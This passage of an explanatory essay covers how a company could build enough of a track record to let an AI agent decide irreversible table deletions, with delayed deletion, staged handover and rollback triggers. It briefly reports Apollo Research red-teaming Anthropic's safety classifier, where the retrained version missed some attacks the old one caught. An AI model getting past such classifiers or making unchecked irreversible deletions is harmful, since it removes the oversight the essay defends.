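Another option is to delay the irreversible step. An agent asked to delete a table could make it inaccessible for 30 days before destroying it, and tell the engineer and everyone who had recently used the table. If a program that still needs the table stops working, people will notice while they can still restore the data. Nobody would have to recognise the critical case when the request is made. The drawbacks are storage costs and, for personal data, possibly a legal duty to delete it sooner. Delay also doesn't help with actions such as sending an email, which take full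 effect immediately.

### What record would justify a handover?

To show with 95% confidence that an agent gets fewer than 5% of unclear deletions wrong, and so does at least as well as the engineers, the company needs 59 verdicts in a row that the agent was right, which would take about six years to collect. Showing an error rate below one in 1,000 would take 300 years. Requiring that stricter standard before a handover in effect means keeping the engineers, whose 5% error rate is 50 times what the standard allows.

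Matching the engineers may still not be good enough. If 5% is too high a rate for ruinous deletions, the company should change how it handles them, whether an engineer or an agent decides. But it would be a mistake to reject an agent for failing a standard that nobody else meets.

To compare the agent and the engineers fairly, the company would also need to give them the same requests. Only cases where one is right and the other is wrong show which is better. If there were five such cases and the agent was right in all of them, the chance of that result would be only about 3% if the two were equally good. With engineers who err 5% of the time, collecting those five cases would take around 100 verdicts, or ten years. The company could collect them faster by using saved requests from other companies, or staged requests with clear correct answers, though results on staged requests may not carry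 over to real work.

The record should also cover the same kinds of deletion and the same version of the agent, because a new version may lose abilities that the old one had. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, attacked Anthropic's classifier. Anthropic then improved the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. The new version was better overall, but a company that relied on the old one to catch that 2% would have been worse off.

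Handing decisions to the AI in steps limits what the company risks while it collects evidence. It could start with deletions that a tested backup can reverse, then allow permanent deletions of data below a certain value, and leave decisions about the most valuable data to people. A good record at one step is some evidence about the next, but the company would need to check whether the requests become harder to judge as the stakes rise. Policy disputes should stay with whoever has the authority to settle them, however good the AI's record becomes.

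The company should decide in advance what would make it take a decision back from the agent. For example, it could do so if two of the agent's next 40 verdicts turned out to be mistakes. An agent with a 10% error rate would trigger this rule 92% of the time, and one with a 2.4% error rate about 25% of the time. But at ten verdicts a year, the rule would take an average of two years to catch the 10% agent, which would make about four wrong deletions in that time. The company would also need earlier warning signs, such as deletions that engineers reversed during the 30-day delay.

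If neither the engineers nor the agent has a good record, the company can often make inaction the default and keep the data until someone who knows what it is for confirms the deletion. That doesn't work when waiting is dangerous, as it might be while a cyberattack spreads through a network. The company then has to decide beforehand what an agent may do without asking, such as disconnecting a computer that staff can reconnect later. It can then rehearse the attack with the agent and with the staff who would otherwise respond.
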